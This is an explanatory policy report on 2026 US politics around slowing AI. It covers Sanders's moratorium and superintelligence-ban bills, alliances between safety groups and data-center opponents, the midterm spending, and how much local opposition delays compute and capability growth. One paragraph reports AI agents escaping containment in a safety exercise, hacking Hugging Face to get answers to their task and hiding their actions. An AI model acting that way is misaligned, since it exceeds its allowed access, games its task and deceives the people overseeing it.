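On September 23, 2026, six months after the moratorium bill, Sanders proposed such an institution in a bill he unveiled with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* targets AI systems instead of the buildings that house them. It defines superintelligence as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity.

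| | Data center moratorium | Superintelligence ban |
|---|---|---|
| What it would stop | Building and upgrading AI data centers | Superintelligence permanently, other advanced AI development temporarily |
| Existing data centers | Companies could keep training models in them | Companies could not develop advanced AI in them during the pause |
| Federal approval | Left to later laws | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would review development plans and approve systems before deployment |
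| End of the pause | When Congress passes laws meeting eight conditions | When the new department has set safety rules |
| Penalties | No fines or prison terms for building | Up to 20 years in prison in some cases |
| Other countries | Ban on chip exports | International agreements to ban superintelligence |

The second bill would close the largest gap in the first by stopping companies from training more dangerous models on the compute they already have. It would also cover development inside a company, not only public release. But officials can measure a building's megawatts far more easily than a model's ability to overthrow a government. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would also ban systems with certain warning signs, including the ability to deceive people, to modify their own functions or to help design nuclear, chemical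 or biological weapons. Existing models can deceive people, so a strict reading might ban products now on sale.

Some AI company employees endorsed this bill by name. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that nobody should take such a gamble, Cappelletti reported. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking personally, considered "an existential catastrophe for humanity" the most likely outcome of the current path. In the statements reported, both men gave reasons that concern AI itself, and neither mentioned water, electricity or jobs.

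Safety advocates were divided over this bill too. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads the Alliance for Secure AI, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged President Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an enforceable deal on AI. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. The second bill would direct the government to seek such an agreement, but the American pause could begin before one was reached. Leicht's objection about timing therefore applies to both bills.

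### Whether the first bill prepared the ground

The two bills share some ideas. The moratorium bill's findings cite a call by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, for a prohibition on superintelligence, and Sanders proposed one six months later. Both bills would pause an activity until the government had rules in place, and both involve federal approval before companies release AI systems. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, had become allies against data centers. In September, both men attended a conference on AI.

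But more recent events offer a simpler explanation for the second bill. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. They also tried to hide their actions. Sanders referred to the attack when announcing the ban, and Common Dreams describes the bill as a response to security lapses at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Sanders's office, presents the bill as a way to stop companies "from building machines humans cannot control", a danger that those incidents had made much easier to explain.

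The moratorium bill probably helped by making Sanders the best-known advocate of slowing AI and giving him practice drafting legislation to do it, but it did not bring a majority closer. Cappelletti reported that the ban was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree even on milder AI rules, and Trump opposed tighter oversight. Democratic control alone would not be enough to pass either bill, because moderate Democrats had also rejected the first one.

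## Joint campaigns between safety groups and other opponents of AI companies

Neither of Sanders's bills has come near a majority, but safety advocates had already won a vote in Congress alongside unions, child-safety groups and conservative populists. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a clause that would have stopped states from regulating AI. The groups only had to agree to oppose the clause, which is much easier than agreeing on a new law.

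### The Senate's 99–1 vote

House Republicans had put the clause in a large budget bill that spring. It would have barred states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. Supporters argued that companies couldn't reasonably follow 50 sets of rules. Opponents replied that Congress had passed no rules to replace them.

Forty state attorneys general from both parties objected, as did 17 Republican governors. Child-safety groups wanted states to be able to regulate the chatbots that minors use. Musicians and actors wanted to keep laws such as Tennessee's, which protects performers' voices from unauthorized copying. Unions wanted rules on AI at work. Safety advocates hoped states would regulate the most capable models, since Congress had not.

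Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* describes the final days of the fight. Transformer is an AI policy newsletter whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, has also given millions to AI safety work. On a Sunday, Senators Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Ted Cruz of Texas agreed to shorten the ban to five years and exempt rules on child safety and performers' likenesses. Blackburn accepted partly because the deal seemed likely to help a children's online safety bill. That night, the legal research group LawAI produced an analysis showing the wording might not protect those rules.

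Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday, while Steve Bannon and the conservative lawyer Mike Davis reportedly called Blackburn's office. By late Monday, Blackburn had abandoned the deal and backed an amendment to remove the whole clause. Cruz saw that the clause was doomed and endorsed the amendment too. The lopsided result exaggerates the strength of the opposition, because the clause still had a good chance of passing a day earlier.

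Transformer gives much of the credit to LawAI and to two advocacy groups, Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, but considers the vote more a victory for opponents of big technology companies than for AI safety. Blackburn had been willing to accept the ban as long as it exempted rules protecting children and performers. Transformer guesses that a ban covering only rules on extreme risks would have passed.

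### Why blocking a law is easier

Each group could oppose the clause to protect a different state law. They did not need opinions on each other's issues, such as voice cloning for an actors' union or frontier model testing for a safety group. To pass a federal law, they would have had to agree on what it required, who enforced it and which demands to drop. Sanders's moratorium bill avoids those choices by including almost everyone's demands, which is one reason it has so little support among centrists.

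The narrow Republican majority also helped the campaign. The budget bill needed only a simple majority, but a handful of Republican defectors could endanger any clause in it. A new AI law would normally need 60 votes in the Senate.

Safety advocates gained a lot from the vote. California enacted a transparency law for frontier developers in September 2025, and New York followed in December. A ten-year ban on state AI laws would probably have made both unenforceable. But opponents can easily split an alliance like this by exempting whatever most of its members care about. Cruz tried to do this, but the attempt failed over the wording of the exemption.

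### Later attempts at preemption

Republican leaders tried to add preemption of state AI laws to the annual defense bill in late 2025, but dropped it. President Trump then acted without Congress. The table lists the main attempts since then. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes most of them.

| Date | Attempt | Position in late November 2026 |
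|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Executive order creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws and denies some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | In force, but untested in court |
| March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American AI Act would freeze state laws on AI development for three years | Not passed |
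| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's | Still a proposal |
| 2026 | FRONTIER Act would bar some new state duties on AI developers | Sponsors are rewriting it |

Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed the executive actions, arguing that neither a president nor an agency can erase state law. But the administration can still pressure states. The Justice Department and xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with a weaker one before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped important safety and testing requirements. Colorado had already delayed the original law once, so the lawsuits may not have been the main reason the state replaced it.

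The June draft would have required audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Safety advocates had wanted such audits for years, but unions and consumer advocates opposed the draft, and House Democrats rejected it within hours. The allies again had different reasons for objecting. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

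The FRONTIER Act could divide them more effectively. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote it to block new state requirements for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce their general laws. The bill would therefore let states do most of what child-safety groups and unions want from them, but restrict the rules that AI safety advocates have worked hardest to pass. This is close to the narrow ban that Transformer said would have succeeded in 2025.

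On November 19, Trahan proposed "floor preemption" as a way around this. The federal law would set a minimum, and states could keep any more protective rules. Every ally could then keep its strongest state laws. Companies would gain much less, because they would still have to follow the strictest states' rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the trade group is arguing for a single national rulebook instead. Someone would also have to decide which of two different rules is more protective.

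Congress had not passed any of these proposals by the end of November 2026. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects them to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in early 2027, with narrower preemption and mandatory testing of the most powerful models. President Trump would still have to sign it, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override a veto.

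### The actors' union and California's SB 1047

In 2024, SAG-AFTRA supported California's SB 1047, an early case of a union helping to promote a safety bill. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. The companies it would have regulated fought it hard.

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, endorsed the AI safety bill SB 1047 while the union's own AI bills were also before Governor Newsom. In September 2024, Newsom signed two bills protecting performers from unauthorized digital replicas, then vetoed SB 1047 less than two weeks later. The endorsement gave SB 1047 famous supporters, but Newsom could satisfy the actors without signing it.

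Some safety advocates concluded from the veto that moderation doesn't work. They argued that if companies would fight even a bill with fairly light requirements, only a mass movement could overcome them, and that such a movement would need people with other complaints about AI.

### Protests in London and San Francisco

On February 28, 2026, the safety group PauseAI and a left-leaning group called Pull the Plug held a joint march in London. Phil Hazelden, a programmer who believes AI could destroy humanity, attended and was disappointed. Understanding AI quotes his complaint that the mood was "a sort of generic lefty anti-big-tech thing". He accepted that groups with deep disagreements should work together where they can, but felt that Pull the Plug was not cooperating in return.

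That is one participant's opinion, but joint protests do have this problem. A senator can vote against a clause without explaining why, whereas people at a march hear speeches for one another's causes. Someone who came to warn about extinction also adds to the crowd for every other cause the speakers promote.

The Stop the AI Race protest in San Francisco three weeks later avoided much of this by asking for less. Trazzi, its organizer, said the aim was to make a specific request that AI companies' leaders and staff might support, rather than to hold the largest possible anti-AI protest. Protesters asked for a conditional pause without specifying how to define or enforce it. Several speakers talked about chatbots encouraging teenagers to kill themselves, although most of the people Understanding AI interviewed were mainly afraid of AI taking over.

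The turnout of 200 was much larger than at earlier American safety protests, which had drawn around 25 people. Trazzi had also gone on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's office in September 2025 to demand a similar commitment. Four months later, a journalist asked the company's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would advocate a pause if all the other companies took part, and he answered, "I think so." This did not commit Google to a pause, because the other companies had not been persuaded to take part.

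### Humans First

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy nonprofit, helped create a new group to try to build a broader movement. Two of its staff incorporated what became Humans First in January 2026, and CAIS gave it a startup loan, according to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*. The group began as nonpartisan, with one coalition on the left and another on the right.

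It recruited Amy Kremer to lead its efforts on the right. Kremer was an early organizer of the Tea Party, the conservative protest movement that began in 2009. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another former Tea Party organizer, had recommended her as someone who could gather large crowds of ordinary people. Republican voters seemed receptive. In a 2025 Pew poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life.

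The nonpartisan version lasted about a month after its public launch in March. In April, Humans First became a conservative organization with Kremer as chair, and the left coalition began to form a separate group. Kremer said the two sides split because each side's supporters would distrust an organization tied to the other. Attacks from the right probably contributed. Critics with influence in the White House called Humans First a front for effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much AI safety work. Joe Allen, a conservative writer who had helped start the group, left over the split.

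Humans First then turned to data centers. It held a national day of protest in the summer of 2026 and announced a September bus tour against the facilities. In Kenilworth, New Jersey, more than 30 people marched toward the site of a planned CoreWeave data center. They included Democrats, Republicans and people unhappy with both parties. Those who spoke to Transformer knew little about Humans First beyond its name. The local organizer, Renee Spaziani, had only just learned who Kremer was and said, "My focus is on opposing the data center."

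CAIS had helped start a group that could get people to protest, but the Kenilworth protesters wanted to stop one building. If CoreWeave gave up the site, they might well stop protesting. But Kremer makes the case for AI safety to lawmakers, so the protests could strengthen that lobbying by showing that voters care.

Kremer also brings a risk. Kremer did not take part in the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, but helped obtain the permit for the rally that preceded it. Nathan Leamer, who helps lead the advocacy arm of the industry-backed super PAC Leading the Future, has compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille.

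Violence by anyone makes such comparisons more damaging. In April 2026, someone fired shots at the home of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center. The shooter left a note opposing data centers. Days later, an attacker threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. A movement that joins with others can't vet everyone who adopts its slogans, and one attack could drive away the moderate politicians it needs.

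### Rival candidates in the 2026 primaries

Safety advocates and the left have sometimes supported opposing candidates. In the Democratic primary for North Carolina's fourth congressional district, Sanders endorsed Nida Allam against Representative Valerie Foushee. A super PAC (a group that can spend unlimited sums on elections) led by the safety advocate Brad Carson backed Foushee, who won narrowly in March.

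In San Francisco, Scott Wiener ran for Nancy Pelosi's seat in Congress. One of his rivals, Saikat Chakrabarti, had been chief of staff to Representative Ocasio-Cortez, who worked with Sanders on the moratorium. Carson's network, Public First, gave another $3 million in October to a super PAC supporting Wiener, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Wiener won the seat in November.

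These contests show that a safety group may prefer a reliable ally in Congress to a candidate from the movement that opposes data centers. Since primaries depend on many other issues, this doesn't mean that the two camps want opposite AI policies.

### Safety-funded spending in the midterms

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections by November 6. About $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that favored regulation. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives a larger total of $250 million because it includes the cryptocurrency industry's super PACs.

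| Network | Backers or leaders | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors at Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Lost all three competitive races it entered; won in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its nonprofit arm | Four Democrats won; four of five Republicans lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI company employees; unions of teachers and professors | All five candidates it opposed lost |
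| Tomorrow Together | Led by a former official of Kamala Harris's 2024 campaign | All six candidates it opposed lost |

Guardrails Alliance comes closest to a jointly funded campaign, with money from both AI workers and educators' unions. Public First's largest backer, by contrast, is a leading AI developer, which many opponents of AI companies would not regard as an ally.

The campaigns' record is less impressive than it looks. Gage credits Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together with defeating all 11 of their targets, but this counts Senator Jon Husted of Ohio twice because both groups opposed him, so the total is ten people. *Democratic pro-AI regulation PAC spends against Senate Republicans* (Gold, 2026) reports that Tomorrow Together spent $2.5 million on ads against Husted and Senator Roger Marshall of Kansas. Nearly all the targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained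 more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. Public First's record supports the warning, because its candidates mostly won or lost with their party.

Leading the Future's defeats may matter more than its opponents' victories, because politicians who had feared the industry's money now have less reason to. The Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, its largest bet of the general election, lost, and Public First called the outcome "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

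### Data centers as a campaign theme

More than 130 Democratic campaigns for Congress or governor ran ads against technology companies or data centers, according to a count quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) found that the party's suggested messages mentioned AI and data centers in almost half of the key House races, often attacking Republicans over $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. In South Carolina, the winning Democrat called her opponent "Data Center Darline". A super PAC backed by Trump attacked Democrats over their own links to data centers.

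It is less clear how much the safety-funded groups used these themes in their own ads. One campaign ad in Montana did feature the safety researcher Paul Christiano saying that AI might cause human extinction. Ads about tax breaks and electricity bills probably helped elect people who will vote for AI regulation, but those candidates promised voters cheaper electricity rather than safer models.

Polls don't show that AI decided many votes. Fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times/Siena poll named AI or data centers as their most important issue. But in an NBC exit poll cited by Gage, 56% called them a crucial or major factor. The two results are compatible if most people care about AI as part of a larger worry about jobs, corruption or the cost of living.

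Democrats are already divided over what to do about AI. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) quotes a party insider who said "There is no plan" and describes three groups: progressives who favor moratoria and protection for workers, business-friendly Democrats who prefer agreements that benefit host communities, and others who have adopted the safety lobby's demands.

### What safety organizations say about data centers

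Safety organizations have no common position on data centers. Humans First wants to stop them, but CAIS, which helped create Humans First, did not respond when Transformer asked about the group. Jason Hausenloy, who leads policy at CAIS, said in a personal capacity that Humans First fit CAIS's mission because both wanted ordinary people rather than an elite to make the decisions. A person could accept this argument about who holds power without opposing any particular data center.

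Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at the San Francisco protest. Researchers at the institute have proposed an international agreement under which governments would monitor all but very small clusters of AI chips and restrict the training of more capable models. The proposal does not address noise, water or electricity bills, so a quiet, solar-powered site would face the same controls as xAI's plant in Southaven.

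According to Irwin and colleagues, the safety lobby's main demands in Congress are independent audits of frontier models and limits on chip exports to rival countries, neither of which requires towns to refuse data centers. Public First also has to work with both parties, including Republicans who want the construction jobs. It may have a financial reason for caution because Anthropic rents data centers on a huge scale, but there is no evidence that this has influenced its positions.

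Honesty is another reason to stay out of local fights, because a safety group that repeats an exaggerated claim about water may lose credibility when it warns about something harder to check. Other advocates answer that correcting residents does more harm than good, since it sounds like experts once again telling people they are wrong. A group could instead say nothing about water and support residents on objections it shares, such as those to secret agreements between officials and developers. That would be honest, but it might not satisfy residents who want help stopping the project.

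## How much the opposition slows computing growth and AI capability

Safety advocates who join a campaign against a data center gain time only if the campaign slows the growth of computing. A list of canceled projects isn't enough to show that, because it leaves out what companies did build. *Datacenters 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel, 2026) forecasts that companies worldwide will add more than 50 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2027, roughly as much as the world had accumulated by the end of 2024. Permanently stopping a 500-megawatt campus would remove about 1% of that addition.

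The three work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on chips and data centers. Not everyone accepts their number. The investor Brad Gerstner guessed that companies would build only about 25 gigawatts in 2027. SemiAnalysis replied that just 40 of the several hundred campuses in advanced construction would deliver more than 24 gigawatts. Most of those 40 were over half finished and already had their outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Gerstner's guess therefore looks too low, though 50 could still be too high.

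### The dispute over capacity due in 2026

In February 2026, the research firm Sightline Climate estimated that 30% to 50% of the data center capacity expected in 2026 might be delayed. Data Center Frontier's *Community Opposition Emerges as New Gatekeeper for AI Data Center Expansion* (2026) lists power shortages, permitting problems and organized local opposition among the causes. By April, headlines claimed that half of America's planned data centers had been delayed or canceled.

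Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reports that a record of nearly 6 gigawatts of capacity came online in 2025, and that a Sightline analyst still expected 2026 to beat it. The delays were measured against developers' announcements, which had grown much faster than construction.

Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, disputed the estimate on two grounds. First, Sightline had found about 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, out of roughly 12 gigawatts due in 2026, but SemiAnalysis's satellite images showed more than 5 gigawatts under construction at the sites of just two large cloud companies. Second, most of the capacity Sightline counted as late had only been announced. One company had promised a 5-gigawatt "Data City", with the first 300 megawatts due to open in 2026, but its website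 had little more than a contact button and satellite images showed no work on the site. Getting from a land purchase to a working data center can take more than four years.

SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in making rival forecasts look careless, and outsiders can't check its full model, but its record supports it on this point. Over the six months to June, its forecast for the end of 2026 changed by about 1% for data centers that the largest cloud companies build themselves in North America, and by less than 5% for those they rent. When the firm cut its longer-term forecasts sharply in November, it left its 2026 forecast almost unchanged. So Sightline was probably right that many announced projects would miss their dates, but few of those projects would have supplied computing in 2026 anyway.

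### Projects that opposition did delay

Opposition can seriously delay a well-funded project that has another weakness. Project Jupiter, an Oracle campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, planned to run on two gas plants. The developer asked for emission limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, just under the Clean Air Act's 250-ton threshold. State regulators calculated that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. After receiving about 7,155 public comments, they ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months.

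Oracle then replaced the turbines with fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons a year. But fuel cells also need gas, and the state's land office had refused to let the pipeline cross state land. Environmental groups intervened in the federal pipeline case, and in May 2026 FERC opened a full review. Knuhtsen and colleagues moved their forecast for the campus's first power from 2027 to 2029. According to The Week's *Data centers* (2026), Oracle issued a force majeure notice, which protects a company when events outside its control prevent it from fulfilling a contract.

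A delay like that holds up far more computing than a typical local moratorium. SemiAnalysis arrived at the figure of 2.3 gigawatts held up by local bans by checking each project in the areas with moratoria. Tom's Hardware reports that these areas contained about 21 gigawatts of projects, and that only three projects were likely to be late. The others were exempt, did not need the suspended permit, or would not need it until the pause had ended. The 2.3 gigawatts exclude any capacity delayed by Texas's freeze on environmental permits. The estimate fits Miklian's project-level results, which are compatible with early restrictions having no effect on construction, but it had risen from 1.5 gigawatts a month earlier.

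### Capacity at risk after the November elections

The elections of November 2026 put much more planned capacity at risk of a pause than local moratoria had. Thomas (2026) counted nine states whose governor or governor-elect had imposed or promised a pause in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers*. These states hold 158.6 gigawatts of planned capacity, 41% of the national total in the database of Thomas's company, Cleanview. Two days later, Stock and Thornton (2026) reported nearly the same share in *Some 40% of US Planned Data Center Capacity Is in States Wanting a Pause*.

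America may lose less than 41% of its future computing. That percentage is a share of about 387 gigawatts, more than six times what SemiAnalysis expects American companies to add in 2028, so most of it is years away or will never be built. The governors promised pauses only until new rules are in place. They also targeted new construction, so the 56.7 gigawatts already being built around the country are less exposed.

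*The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published two days before the vote, gives a more useful estimate because it counts only capacity due on a particular date. It rates 2027 as largely safe, since about three-quarters of the 33.8 gigawatts due in the top 20 states was already under construction. It projects 62.2 gigawatts of American additions for 2028, most of which had not been started. If the candidates who favored a pause won everywhere they were running, their states would hold roughly 30 of those gigawatts, but if they all lost to less restrictive opponents, the figure would be 5.7.

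| Estimate | Capacity | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis, October | 2.3 of 21 gigawatts | Projects in areas with moratoria that are likely to be late |
| SemiAnalysis, November 1 | 5.7 to 30 of 62.2 gigawatts | Additions due in 2028 in states that might elect a governor who favors a pause |
| Cleanview, November 4 | 158.6 of about 387 gigawatts | All planned projects in states whose governor or governor-elect backs a pause |

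The election result in Texas pushed the exposure toward the high end. Texas accounts for close to 30% of the additions due in 2028, or about 18 gigawatts. The Democrat Gina Hinojosa won the governorship there after promising a moratorium on data center approvals until the legislature passed laws to protect Texans. Candidates who wanted a pause also won in Ohio and Georgia.

How much of this capacity arrives late depends on how long the pauses last. Texas regulators had resumed reviewing data center permits by mid-November, but Hinojosa could stop them again after taking office in January. The Texas legislature meets from January 12 to May 31, 2027, and Republicans hold 19 of the 31 seats in its Senate, so ending a moratorium by legislation would require a deal between the parties. A pause that began in January would last between four and five months if it ended with the session, or seven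 to eight if it continued until the new laws took effect in late summer. Some campuses due in 2028 could still open on time after the shorter pause.

### Finance, equipment and chips

It is easy to exaggerate the opposition's effect, because AI companies' growth slowed in the autumn of 2026 for reasons mostly unrelated to neighbors or voters. American technology stocks lost about $3 trillion in value in November, which President Trump blamed on the Democrats' election victory. MacCarthy and Klaus (2026), in *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers*, point out that AI stocks had been falling since before the election. In mid-October, the advisory firm Gartner estimated that the industry would spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030 and earn only $3.6 trillion from it. Shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI data centers, fell 17% that month.

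SemiAnalysis revised its forecasts on November 13, ten days after the vote. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) attributes the cut to slower revenue growth at the leading AI developers, tighter financing, and delays to 5.8 gigawatts of American data center capacity. *SemiAnalysis Slashes AI Accelerator Outlook*, from the investor newsletter 456X Semi-AI (2026), ranks revenue and financing ahead of the midterms as reasons for the cut.

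The cut also looks larger in dollars than in computing. SemiAnalysis lowered its forecast of spending on AI chips by 19% for 2027 and by 41% for 2029, mostly because it expects lower prices. TMTPost's *机构：将2028年全球AI加速器资本支出预期由1.04万亿美元下调至7580亿美元，降幅高达28%* reports that the forecast for chip shipments from 2026 to 2030 fell by only 17%. The forecast for power demand fell by about a third, but 60% of the reduction for 2030 came from SemiAnalysis expecting chips to need less electricity than it had assumed.

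Opposition may be causing some of the tighter financing, because lenders hesitate to fund a data center campus that may lose its permits. But investors who doubt that AI will earn enough would hold back even without opposition.

Physical shortages also limit computing growth. 李 reports in *SemiAnalysis：美国电网容量2027年或转负，AI数据中心被迫走向"自备电源"时代* that SemiAnalysis expected annual additions to American data center demand to rise from 21 gigawatts in 2026 to 84 in 2030, while the grid gains only about 15 gigawatts of dependable supply a year for all its customers. Transformers, gas turbines and circuit breakers take three to four years to arrive. A canceled project can help others get this equipment sooner, because the manufacturer gives its place in the queue to the next buyer.

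Opposition slows computing growth more if data centers are scarcer than chips, and analysts disagree about which will be scarcer. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues think memory and processor chips may become the tightest constraint in 2027 and 2028. The columnist Chris Bryant, quoted in The Week, fears that companies will instead end up with "too many chips and not enough operable server farms."

### Moving to other states and countries

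Large developers prepare for refusals by holding land in several places. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe developers withdrawing a proposal before a vote, so that opponents elsewhere can't cite a public rejection, and then moving to a friendlier county or to land that needs fewer approvals. Even after the elections, states without a pause held 59% of planned American capacity. A developer that moves rarely has to start over completely, though it still loses time if the new site has no grid connection.

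Moving data centers abroad is harder, partly because residents there object too. *The great data centre slowdown has begun* (Khanna, 2026) reports that more than 100 groups began two days of protests across 15 European countries on November 6, and that residents have resisted data centers in Chile, India, the suburbs of Tokyo, Johor in Malaysia and Batam in Indonesia. Malaysia and Indonesia had attracted large investments while Singapore paused construction. In Finland, Google had to halt work on two data centers after a local outcry led to an environmental review. Finland and India are two of the strongest alternatives to the United States in the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

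The American record shows that protests do not always stop construction, and Khanna gives no figures for lost capacity. The size of the American industry is a firmer reason to doubt that it could move abroad quickly. The 20 leading states account for 33.8 of the 50 or so gigawatts that SemiAnalysis expects worldwide in 2027, which leaves at most about 16 for all other countries combined. If developers tried to move all 30 exposed gigawatts out of the United States within a year, the rest of the world would have to build almost three times as much as planned. Some of the exposed capacity could move abroad over several years, but a sudden American pause would probably reduce the world's computing for a while.

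### A model of slower computing growth

Researchers need a measure of AI capability to connect it with computing. One measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the time horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

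Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, ask what would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly. Their model starts with two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is the compute used for training, and A measures how efficiently algorithms use that compute. F can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve. E is the compute used for experiments, and λ and β are positive numbers. A larger β means that new ideas get harder to find at a faster rate as algorithms improve.

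Extra compute therefore helps twice, by allowing larger training runs and by allowing more experiments that lead to better algorithms. If experiments grow at a steady rate, algorithms eventually improve at a rate proportional to it. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, which gives their main result:

growth rate of Y = c × growth rate of (C + E)

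The constant c combines how strongly the time horizon responds to training compute with how strongly algorithms respond to experiments. If the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of the time horizon halves too. For example, if a company's compute doubled every year instead of quadrupling, its models' time horizon would take twice as long to double.

The result holds only if a given percentage increase in training compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage, so the three researchers tested this on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share nearly the same algorithms but differ in training compute. If the assumption is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give straight lines with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation across 30 data points,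 and 95% after adjusting for models trained on an inefficient mix of size and data. The estimated slope implies that doubling training compute with the same algorithms lengthens the time horizon by about 37%.

This is supporting evidence rather than proof, because the researchers inferred many of the time horizons from other benchmarks and tested only two model families. They also saw the lines flatten slightly among the largest models. If this flattening is real, a slowdown in compute would cause longer delays than in their main forecast, because each gain would need more compute than the last.

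That forecast is based on OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. If the earlier growth continued, AI would complete month-long tasks half the time by 2029. With the slowdown, it would do so in 2033. The slowdown would delay an 80% success rate on those tasks by seven years. The delays are so long because the milestones are distant, so most of the progress toward them would happen at the slower rate. They come from a lasting change in one company's growth for financial reasons, which is very different from a pause of a few months in several states.

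### Two illustrations of the delay

A one-time loss of compute causes only a short delay when compute is growing fast. Suppose a company's compute triples every year. If it loses 10% of that compute and never makes up the loss, but keeps growing at the same rate, it reaches each later level of compute about 1.2 months late. A 30% loss delays it by 3.9 months. The delay in months is 12 × ln(1/(1 − loss)) / ln 3, where loss is the fraction of compute lost and ln is the natural logarithm.

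The same formula gives a rough idea of what the capacity estimates mean. If compute triples in a year, two-thirds of the year-end total is new, so losing 15% of the year's additions reduces that total by 10%. The table assumes that all of the industry's new computing is American and that none of the lost capacity moves elsewhere.

| Capacity lost | Share of the year's additions | Share of total compute | Delay |
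|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 of 38 gigawatts (local moratoria, 2027) | 6% | 4% | About two weeks |
| 5.8 of 62.2 gigawatts (delays in SemiAnalysis's November forecast, if all fell in 2028) | 9% | 6% | About three weeks |
| 30 of 62.2 gigawatts (all exposed capacity, 2028) | 48% | 32% | About four months |

The table probably overstates the delays, since other countries also add computing and some blocked projects move elsewhere. The delays are also temporary, because the delayed campuses eventually open. But the table leaves out projects that developers never propose because they expect resistance, and nobody has a good estimate of those.

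A lasting cut in compute growth delays distant milestones more than near ones. For example, going from tasks that fill a working day to tasks that fill a working year takes eight doublings in task length, or 56 months at seven months per doubling. If compute growth falls by 10% and stays there, the model by Whitfill and colleagues implies that each doubling takes about 7.8 months, so AI reaches the milestone 6.2 months later.

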